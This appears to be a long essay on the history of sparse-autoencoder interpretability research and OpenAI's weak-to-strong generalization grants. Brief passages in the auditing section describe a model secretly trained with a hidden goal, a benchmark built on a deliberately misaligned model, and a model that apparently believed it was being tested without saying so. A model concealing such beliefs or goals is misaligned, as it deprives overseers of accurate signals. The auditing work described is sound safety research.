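Researchers had also hoped to use latents to change what a model writes, as in Golden Gate Claude. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts per setting. Another language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a method couldn't score well by making the model babble about the concept.

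| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activity on texts containing the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It did better than SAEs at both steering and detection.

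The low detection score of 0.695 mostly reflects bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used 144 examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, though a classifier that only counted words did almost as well. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. They acknowledged that poor automatic labels were at least partly responsible for the results.

More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Latents chosen this way steered the larger Gemma model about as well as fine-tuning had in AxBench, though usually less well than prompting. But they kept only the best matches, at most 50 for each forum, whereas the fine-tuning score came from Wu and colleagues' random sample of concepts. They showed that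 some latents steer well, which AxBench had made look doubtful, but their results are much weaker evidence of how well a typical latent steers.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that a model answered correctly with the four options in every possible order, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model. Setting a biology latent to zero had no effect, but forcing it to a negative value did. Doing this to one latent, which was active on text about evolution and natural selection, changed the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and barely affected its predictions on other text.

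Removing knowledge of several topics required using several latents at once, and the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing method that retrains the model. On the newer model, the SAE method damaged answers to unrelated exam questions more than retraining did. It seemed to harm general text prediction less, but not by enough to make SAEs the better tool.

### Faults inside the dictionaries

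Some researchers compared SAEs with other methods, and others examined the latents themselves. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied absorption, the fault that Matryoshka SAEs were later meant to reduce. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent for words beginning with S was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent had taken over the general concept for that word. When the researchers removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, the latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

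A small calculation shows how much this reduces the SAE's penalty. Suppose the activity for "short" consists of one unit in the "starts with S" direction and one unit in a "short" direction at right angles to it. Two latents with a value of 1 each incur a penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activity with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41, so training favours the solution with a gap. Chanin and colleagues proved a more general version of this and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries identified first letters as well as a linear probe, so SAEs had already lost to a simple baseline, though hardly on a practical task.

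The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights, which undermines the hope that it can list a model's true concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in those weights, paired their latents as closely as possible and counted the near matches. In a small model, 42% of the latents had a match in the other SAE, compared with 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Many of those were easy to interpret, so any single dictionary leaves out concepts that another would have found. The newer TopK design, one of the surge's popular improvements, made this problem worse, since TopK dictionaries agreed with each other less than the older kind did.

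Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this instability matters less than it seems. The latents that reappear across runs account for most of the performance in reconstructing the activity and predicting text, while the others mostly respond to rare surface details and have little effect individually.

Another problem was with the scores researchers had used to show that latents are readable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings the latents scored about as well as those from trained models. Text has a sparse structure, since any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve that structure. But latents from random networks mostly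 responded to one or a few words, while those from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. SAEs can therefore find learned concepts, but a high average score doesn't prove that they have.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. Some of the SAE's weights were fixed at random values or kept close to them, and the rest were trained. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for readability and 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The two kinds did equally well at editing facts in the model. This is limited evidence against SAEs, because in one version each latent's pattern only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a pattern can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something the SAE has learned.

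Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, which is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activity from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on it. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. Researchers who judged an SAE by how well it reconstructed activity, as most did in 2024, could not have seen that so many concepts were missing.

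### Was this quick?

DeepMind's announcement came between 17 and 18 months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. The table leaves out the work from 2026 and adds a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found that SAE latents were worse than plain neurons at separating geographical facts in GPT-2 small.

| Published | Work | What it found | Months after Anthropic's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
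| September 2024 | Chaudhary and Geiger | Neurons separate facts better than latents | 11 |
| September 2024 | Chanin and colleagues | Latents have unpredictable gaps | 11 |
| October 2024 | Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning has similar or worse side effects than retraining | 12 |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Simpler methods steer and detect better | 15 |
| January 2025 | Paulo and Belrose | Most latents change with the random start | 15 |
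| January 2025 | Heap and colleagues | Latents from random networks often score as well | 15 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones | 16 |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues | SAE probes do worse on unfamiliar prompts | 17 |

This is fast compared with the quarter of a century that researchers spent on depression genes. It is even faster counted from the release of Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024. Farrell and colleagues published within about three months of the release, and Kantamneni and colleagues within about seven. Both groups and the AxBench team used Gemma Scope's dictionaries. Otherwise, each group would first have had to train good SAEs on a fairly large model.

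Training programs also supplied much of the scrutiny. Kantamneni and Engels did their work at MATS, as did Farrell and Lau, and most of the absorption paper's authors were at LASR Labs, a similar program in London. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for AxBench. Steering programs probably enlarged the surge, but they also paid for some of the work that dampened it. Newcomers may be well suited to this kind of testing, because comparing a method with a baseline is a well-defined project that can fit into a fellowship, and they have no earlier papers on the method to defend.

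The groups' agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests, though. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the Kantamneni paper and the DeepMind report, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the DeepMind report and the unlearning paper. The AxBench team, mostly at Stanford, thanked Nanda for advice on choosing latents. The four practical tests also relied largely on Gemma Scope. An unusual flaw in its dictionaries could have skewed all four results, and DeepMind's further training on conversations showed that the dictionaries did account for part of the gap in its own test. The replication on Llama makes it unlikely that such a flaw explains all of the results.

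Paulo and Belrose, who trained their own SAEs, found a clear example of this risk. DeepMind told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. Another group had already reported that latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 match up well, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed. A hundred projects using Gemma Scope could all have agreed on the result and been misled.

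The small number of earlier tests is also evidence against crediting the crowd. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature, they knew of only two negative results on downstream tasks, by Chaudhary and Geiger and by Farrell and colleagues. They listed only three positive ones, each a detailed study of a single example. So early reports of failure were rare mainly because very few people had run a test that SAEs could fail, rather than because people hid failures. Forum members wrote 100 posts about SAEs in 2024, while the author lists of the four practical tests described above name 21 people in total.

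DeepMind's team came to a similar view of its own work. In a forum post in December 2025, it wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had made significant tactical errors. It had measured progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a somewhat lower error meant for anything it cared about. The team felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make a model's activity readable in general. It learned far more from practical tasks, and thought it would have moved much faster if it had used them from the start. Without them, it doubted it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence.

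The team made this judgment in hindsight, in a post urging other researchers to adopt practical tasks, so it had some reason to sharpen the contrast. But it was also admitting that it had wasted some of its own time, and its account fits its publication record. Its main SAE papers of 2024 introduced the gated and JumpReLU designs and Gemma Scope, and its first big practical comparison came out in March 2025.

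### What a smaller field could have found

Without the crowd, three researchers starting at the beginning of 2024 could have finished a modest comparison of SAEs with linear probes by that summer, eight or nine months before DeepMind's announcement. Linear probes were already years old and took very little compute to train, and training code and SAEs for GPT-2 small were both public by February 2024. Little of this is guesswork, since Chaudhary and Geiger did something similar with the same model in a two-author paper.

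The field did a lot of work before that paper. Suppose the equivalent of only 30 people worked full-time on SAEs during the 11 months before September 2024, which is well below Arb Research's estimate for 2025. They would have done about 27 person-years of work before the first negative result on a downstream task. This total is rough, but it suggests that the wait depended more on what people chose to do than on how many of them there were.

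What the three would have found is less certain. SAEs would probably have lost, because Kantamneni and colleagues saw no significant improvement in probing between the October 2023 design and those of late 2024. But they tested the old design on a model released in mid-2024, with more recent training methods, and nobody has run the same comparison with the SAEs and models of early 2024. GPT-2 small may also be too weak to represent something like harmful intent clearly, in which case linear probes would have done badly too and the test would have shown little.

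The three might even have got the wrong answer. Anthropic's October 2024 comparison included a baseline and still came out slightly in favour of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had posted more favourable results a few months before their paper, and wrote that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they built stronger baselines. On 19.6% of their datasets, SAE probes that used the whole prompt beat ordinary probes that used only the end of it. At that rate, a team that tried five datasets chosen at random would have had about a 66% chance of at least one win to report. With 113 datasets, an occasional win is much less likely to mislead anyone.

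It is also unclear whether a poor result in early 2024 would have persuaded anyone. Defenders could reasonably have blamed it on shrinkage, dead latents or the small size of the model, because researchers fixed the first two within months and the companies soon moved on to much bigger models. The 2025 results were convincing largely because these explanations no longer applied. Ruling them out took better training methods and good dictionaries for a 9-billion-parameter model, and the surge supplied both.

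But a handful of people supplied most of that, and DeepMind's team could have tested its SAEs on a practical task before releasing them or soon afterwards. An earlier answer seems most feasible here, because by the summer of 2024 the team had the model, the SAEs and the skill to train a linear probe. Its results appeared almost eight months after it released Gemma Scope. Some of that time must have gone into the project itself, so starting the test on the day of the release might have saved three or four months, though that figure is a guess. The case for the crowd depends heavily on whether Google would have spent so much computing power on Gemma Scope without a crowd waiting to use it, and we can only guess at that too.

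## Was it right to move researchers away from sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind's change of direction in March 2025 was narrower than its reputation suggests. The team gave lower priority only to basic research on understanding and improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that they weren't committing to giving up on SAEs, and didn't think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. They planned to keep using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour in models. But they speculated that interpretability researchers were "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They thought such a large investment had made most sense while SAEs still looked likely to transform the rest of the field.

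Eight people wrote the post. Arb Research estimated the whole agenda at 50 to 100 full-time equivalents in 2025, so even if all eight had worked only on SAEs, they would have made up 8–16% of it. Their influence was larger than that share, since Nanda had mentored many newcomers.

They still wanted SAE research that would take a known fault, work out why it happens, change the training to fix it, and check that the fault had shrunk, as the Matryoshka design seemed to have done for absorption. They would also have welcomed ways to train passable SAEs with less compute. They wanted fewer new designs that slightly improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

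### A funder had already moved

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. One area was finding out which concepts a model represents, where the funder wanted work "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", then the most widely studied approach.

Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and warned applicants that it set a high bar for three others. Finding concepts was in neither group. Of the seven areas on making models transparent, the only favourite was the practical use of interpretability. Open Philanthropy favoured it because researchers had found few cases where interpretability did better than methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. DeepMind's team reached much the same view about a month later.

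The call set a high bar for three areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, so it mainly directed researchers from a crowded agenda to other existing ones. That suits newcomers but does little for ideas nobody has developed yet. The funder admitted that its list favoured areas its own evaluators knew.

The call was still open when DeepMind's team published, so anyone choosing a project that spring could have read both.

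### Did the tests judge SAEs or interpretability?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was glad that DeepMind's team had run its probing experiments but thought it had drawn the wrong lesson from them. Even if an SAE broke a model's activity into readable concepts perfectly, Marks would not expect a probe that used a few of its latents to handle unfamiliar prompts much better than a linear probe. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and the answer could be no however good the SAE is. A linear probe used only as a classifier requires no understanding of the model, so its success counts against interpretability in general. Marks also saw little reason to have expected interpretability to help with that task.

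A reader of the post raised the related problem that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one used to label the benchmark. If the two concepts differ on 2% of prompts, an SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would get those prompts wrong, while a linear probe trained on the labels could learn the benchmark's concept. The reader suggested predicting something about the model instead, such as whether it will refuse.

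Nanda replied to Marks that the probing experiment was only one reason for the decision. He said SAEs had turned out to have many faults, and their few successes on practical tasks looked niche or contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he thought, good uses should have been easier to find. He also argued that a tool justified by its usefulness should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A close second would have been fine, but the large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

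Nanda's reply is more convincing as a guide to where people should work. Even if Marks is right about what the experiment tested, that is a reason to choose better tasks or to move some people out of interpretability altogether, not to keep researchers on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind's team later described trying to choose better tasks by moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it had a comparative advantage.

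Marks did have a better task in mind, which was to remove a known concept from a model's reasoning without data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's jobs from short biographies may have learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues had shown that a person could read the SAE latents involved, pick out those about gender and switch them off, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that the task had been easier than expected, but still thought that interpretability could solve harder problems of this kind when almost no other method could. Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

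### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and three colleagues defend SAEs differently. In the tests that SAEs failed, researchers had already chosen a concept to detect, add to a model's writing or erase. Other methods do these things well. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the model's original activity, so a probe that uses it starts at a disadvantage, and companies train chatbots to follow instructions, so asking for a concept usually works. But Peng and Movva's group argue that SAEs are especially good at listing concepts nobody has thought of, which a linear probe can't do.

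Much of their evidence comes from a method for generating hypotheses about text. A researcher might have thousands of news headlines and the amount of engagement each received. The researcher trains an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers a language model produces to represent each headline, and selects the latents that best predict engagement. A language model then describes what each latent responds to, and each description becomes a hypothesis about what readers like. The group reports that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than skipping the SAE, prompting a language model directly, or using older methods based on topics and short phrases. Raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

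Their other main example is a study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. Further experiments confirmed this. Nobody could have trained a probe for "rabbit" without first guessing that it mattered. The study used a close relative of SAEs, and DeepMind's team had become less hopeful about that type of tool too.

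*Position* also gives a good explanation of why faulty latents matter less in discovery. Once a latent has led researchers to suspect that headlines about some topic attract readers, they can label the headlines themselves and check. They no longer need the latent, so gaps in what it responds to can't spoil the result, whereas a detector with the same gaps misses cases it should catch.

The distinction fits the results well, but Peng and Movva's group drew it after seeing them, and Movva had also led the work on generating hypotheses. They acknowledge that some SAE methods have also done well with known concepts, for instance in removing them from image generators. The larger problem for alignment is that researchers who train an SAE on embeddings of headlines learn about headlines. That may justify social scientists taking up SAEs, but it gives alignment researchers little reason to keep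 using them. The paper also includes a more relevant example, in which researchers used SAEs to study the human judgments that companies use to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

The two defences also partly conflict. Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's value lies in finding problems nobody had anticipated, and in the biography example the researchers already knew about the concept. Someone persuaded by Marks would work on known concepts without labels, while someone persuaded by *Position* would look for unknown ones.

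Nanda had already said that the best uses of SAEs were in discovery, and leaned toward making discovery the field's central focus. This is compatible with the team's view that the field had over-invested, because too many people can work on a method even if its purpose is good. Another member of the team pointed out that nobody had shown whether SAEs were better at suggesting hypotheses than techniques that need only a model's inputs and outputs, or that don't require expensive training first. For example, Marks had seen an exercise in which teams looked for a goal that researchers had secretly trained into a model. SAEs had seemed impressive, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline.

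Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who writes online as agarriga, called the move away from SAEs an overcorrection. SAEs hadn't helped Garriga-Alonso's own research, and they left about a fifth of the variation in a model's activity unexplained. But a good portion of latents were readable, and researchers hadn't yet tried many possible improvements. For example, an SAE could use earlier words to choose latents, or training could keep adding latents and aggressively discard those that don't work. DeepMind's team agreed that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one. This is a good reason for somebody to keep working on SAEs, but it doesn't settle how many people should, or whether a well-funded company team should be among them.

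### Could the faults be fixed?

Work from 2026 offers evidence for both sides. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs found mostly common concepts. The most common concepts in the artificial data appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. This result counts against using SAEs for discovery in particular, because an unanticipated problem in a model would often be rare. In an easier version of the test, where all 3,200 concepts were equally common, the BatchTopK design closely matched only 3 of them, while TopK found 99.9%.

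Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with artificial activity in *Beyond SAEs* but varied the number of concepts. The scores below measure how closely the learned patterns matched the true ones when all concepts were equally common. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| True concepts | Original SAE design | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
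| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

TopK far outperformed the other designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, but in this study it failed sooner than the original design. Both studies used plausible artificial data, and nobody knows which is closer to a real model, so it would be a mistake to choose a design, or dismiss them all, based on either study.

More importantly, *Beyond SAEs* proposes a repair. An SAE's encoder estimates the value of every latent in a single step. The paper keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with a procedure that starts from a rough answer for each input and improves it repeatedly. It then recalculates the active latents' values without the sparsity penalty, which removes shrinkage. This method recovered the true concepts almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where some concepts were much rarer than others. On real vision and language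 models, dictionaries trained with this method from different random starts agreed with each other 17.6% better than the average for six SAE designs, and the values assigned to latents agreed 35.9% better.

This supports Garriga-Alonso, because instability had been one of the more discouraging findings of early 2025. But it isn't evidence that the new dictionaries are useful, since two runs can agree on latents that help nobody. Computing the values separately for each input is also slower than using an encoder. Choi and colleagues built on the surge by taking their problem from Paulo and Belrose, modelling their artificial data partly on earlier SAE studies, and using the surge's designs as baselines. However, the mathematical technique dates from 2009, so researchers could have used it before the surge.

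Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about current SAEs. They propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic concepts, and prove that under certain conditions larger dictionaries should recover more of these concepts, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method. Some broad concepts disappeared as dictionaries grew, apparently because they split into narrower ones, but reappeared in the largest dictionary.

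These results conflict less than they seem to with the unstable latents that Paulo and Belrose found, because small dictionaries contain mainly common concepts, which should be the easiest to find again. The recommendation to train larger SAEs is more doubtful, because larger dictionaries won't help much if training doesn't find the right patterns. The proof assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary, but in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the concepts, even though each SAE had as many latents as there were concepts.

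For steering, the newer evidence mostly confirms the earlier disappointment. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's predictions changed. The effect was rarely consistent. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word mostly had scattered effects, presumably because the copied word changes each time. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that followed a few patterns. A latent can therefore be readable and important without giving anyone a dependable way to control the model.

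### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs were supposed to solve the problem that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this problem had been greatly exaggerated. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. In one open language model, roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had given the median neuron in their small model a readability score of 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found under 2% of neurons readable.

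Cammarata thinks that better tools and newer models explain the change, and that many triggers that look unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

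Two later studies tested parts of this argument. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another open model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Cammarata co-wrote it with colleagues at Goodfire, so it was not an independent check. An outside check soon followed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold. For somebody trying to trace how a model reached an answer, the number probably matters more than the share.

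In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that pushes a model toward the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The neurons that puzzled researchers in 2023 may therefore have responded to unrelated texts and still been easier to understand than they seemed.

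If this holds up, much of the work on SAEs went into separating concepts that were less tangled than almost everyone assumed. Dozens of teams shared that assumption, so agreement between them could not have shown that it was wrong. It is less clear that the surge drew effort away from a better alternative. The recent studies used newer models, and Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, which nobody could have done well in 2023.

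The neuron researchers did without SAE dictionaries but still drew on other work from the surge. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAEs could, and they used neurons to trace the steps in its computations. Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora had both worked on AxBench, where SAEs lost to simpler methods. They treated SAEs as the method to match, which was possible only because others had developed SAEs so thoroughly.

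In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the baseline that also beat SAEs. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. Since choosing a neuron requires neither labels nor further training, neurons could suit the cases Marks had in mind, where people know the concept but lack the data, without requiring an SAE.

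### Auditing before release

DeepMind's team had mentioned auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model, as one of the more promising uses of SAEs. Anthropic has since reported success at auditing with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a piece of the model's activity in ordinary words, the other reconstructs the activity from that description, and the training aims to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

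Anthropic used these autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They helped diagnose unsafe behaviour and revealed cases where the model apparently thought it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the new tool did better than those with the baselines. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their audit findings by other methods.

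This is the clearest case of a successor that builds on SAEs. It still passes a model's activity through something readable and checks how much survives, but it uses text instead of a list of active latents. Subhash Kantamneni, who had run one of the tests that SAEs failed, worked on it with Marks, who had disputed what such tests could show. Kantamneni, at least, applied what he had learned from SAEs to the new method.

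### Did the crowd leave?

Some of the field moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Forum posts about them fell sharply, but academic papers kept coming. Researchers who stayed include Choi and colleagues in South Korea and Germany, Hoang and colleagues in Germany and India, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg at Cornell. In June 2026, Anthropic was still publishing early work by its fellows on a new type of SAE.

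That division of labour makes DeepMind's decision look sound. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single graphics card, so a university group can afford to look for repairs. Few university groups can study the newest commercial models from the inside or change how a company monitors them. If everybody had abandoned SAEs in 2025, the field might have lost the improvements in *Beyond SAEs*, but Smith and colleagues never called for that, and it didn't happen. Garriga-Alonso was right to object to people who said SAEs don't work and implied that nobody should bother with them. The charge of overcorrection fits them better than it fits DeepMind's team.

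In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had also spent the past year moving away from its long-standing aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons were that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and that the company needs to investigate actual incidents of bad behaviour, so the change doesn't confirm the case against SAEs.

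It is harder to say whether the successors have become crowded, because nobody seems to have counted the people working on them. At least one already has variants. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which reads off the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. By October, other researchers had proposed an R-lens, and Anthropic had published a J++ lens, whose main change is to discard noisy data. This resembles the spring of 2024, when new kinds of SAE appeared every few weeks. But the J++ lens incorporates the R-lens's improvement, and its developers compared all three lenses on how reliably they reveal the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which is closer to what users want than reconstruction error was.

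Research on neurons is also gathering pace. Five of the works described above appeared in October and November 2026, although five publications from three groups is still a small number. Practical comparisons have come sooner than they did for SAEs, but how much sooner depends on the starting point. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons against trained classifiers within two months of Cammarata's essay, but about ten months after the January paper by Arora and colleagues. The first negative result for SAEs on a practical task took 11 months. Researchers in 2026 also had an easier job, because they already knew which baselines to use.

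## What followed OpenAI's grants for weak-to-strong generalization?

OpenAI announced a new alignment agenda and $10 million in grants in a post on 14 December 2023, *Weak-to-strong generalization*. This case shows the early effects of a steering program better than the surge of work on sparse autoencoders, which funders' calls did little to start. But the effect of the grants is hard to separate from that of the striking paper and free code OpenAI released the same day.

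The agenda addresses a problem with how companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people won't be able to tell reliably whether it is safe to run, which will make them weak supervisors of a stronger system. No system that strong existed in 2023, so OpenAI's researchers had a small model supervise a large one.

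### The experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a series of models with the same general design as GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, with plenty of mistakes, and they trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well the student could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

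PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 0. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap is small. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

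| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful change | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | About half, with a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as student | Reward the student for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Use a chain of models, each teaching a larger one | Higher, especially for large students |
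| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First train the student on the text of the answers, without the ratings | 10–20 points higher |

The confidence method adds a term to training that lets the student model keep its own answer when the teacher's label disagrees. If the student gives a 90% probability that a film review is positive and the teacher has labelled it negative, ordinary training pushes the student toward the label. The extra term pushes it back toward its own answer, so a wrong label does less damage. The method helped most when the student was far larger than its teacher, and did slightly worse than ordinary training with smaller students.

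The last row, reward modelling, matters most for alignment. In this step, developers turn people's ratings into a signal for training a chatbot. When the student was much larger than its teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the data once, because it was learning the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment, along with the extra training on text, brought recovery to 30–40%. But Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman system. They called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend deploying them.

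### What the $10 million was for

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* invited work on the safety of superhuman systems in general. It listed weak-to-strong generalization first among topics that also included interpretability, scalable oversight and honesty. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, so $10 million would pay for between 5 and 100 grants. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

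OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, on the program. A commenter on a forum post by Yadav wrote, without giving a source, that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

OpenAI's original plan would have steered researchers more strongly toward weak-to-strong generalization. In a talk on 9 December, Burns (2023) promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the next year, plus $7 million in grants across several topics. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved that money into the grants, which meant it could go to interpretability or any other topic on the list instead of only to weak-to-strong generalization.

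OpenAI said grantees had to send a short progress email every quarter and make their results public at the end. The second requirement should have revealed failures as well as successes, but there seems to be no public collection of what the grantees found.

Little is known about who received the grants. The University of Virginia's engineering school names Yu Meng, who works on training methods for AI, as a recipient. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one of its authors, but the paper is about governing AI and has little to do with small models teaching large ones. The acknowledgements of the weak-to-strong papers would show how many of them the program supported, but nobody seems to have gone through them.

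OpenAI took grant applications until 18 February 2024 and promised replies within four weeks, so the grants are unlikely to have paid for anything published before mid-March. At least two follow-ups came out in February. One applied the idea to models that process images. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented the other, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, as a follow-up to OpenAI's work. The first theoretical papers appeared by May, which leaves little time for a grant to have produced them. The hope of a grant may have encouraged some of these authors, but OpenAI's paper and code were enough to start the work. The money could have had more influence on what came later.

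### After the team dissolved

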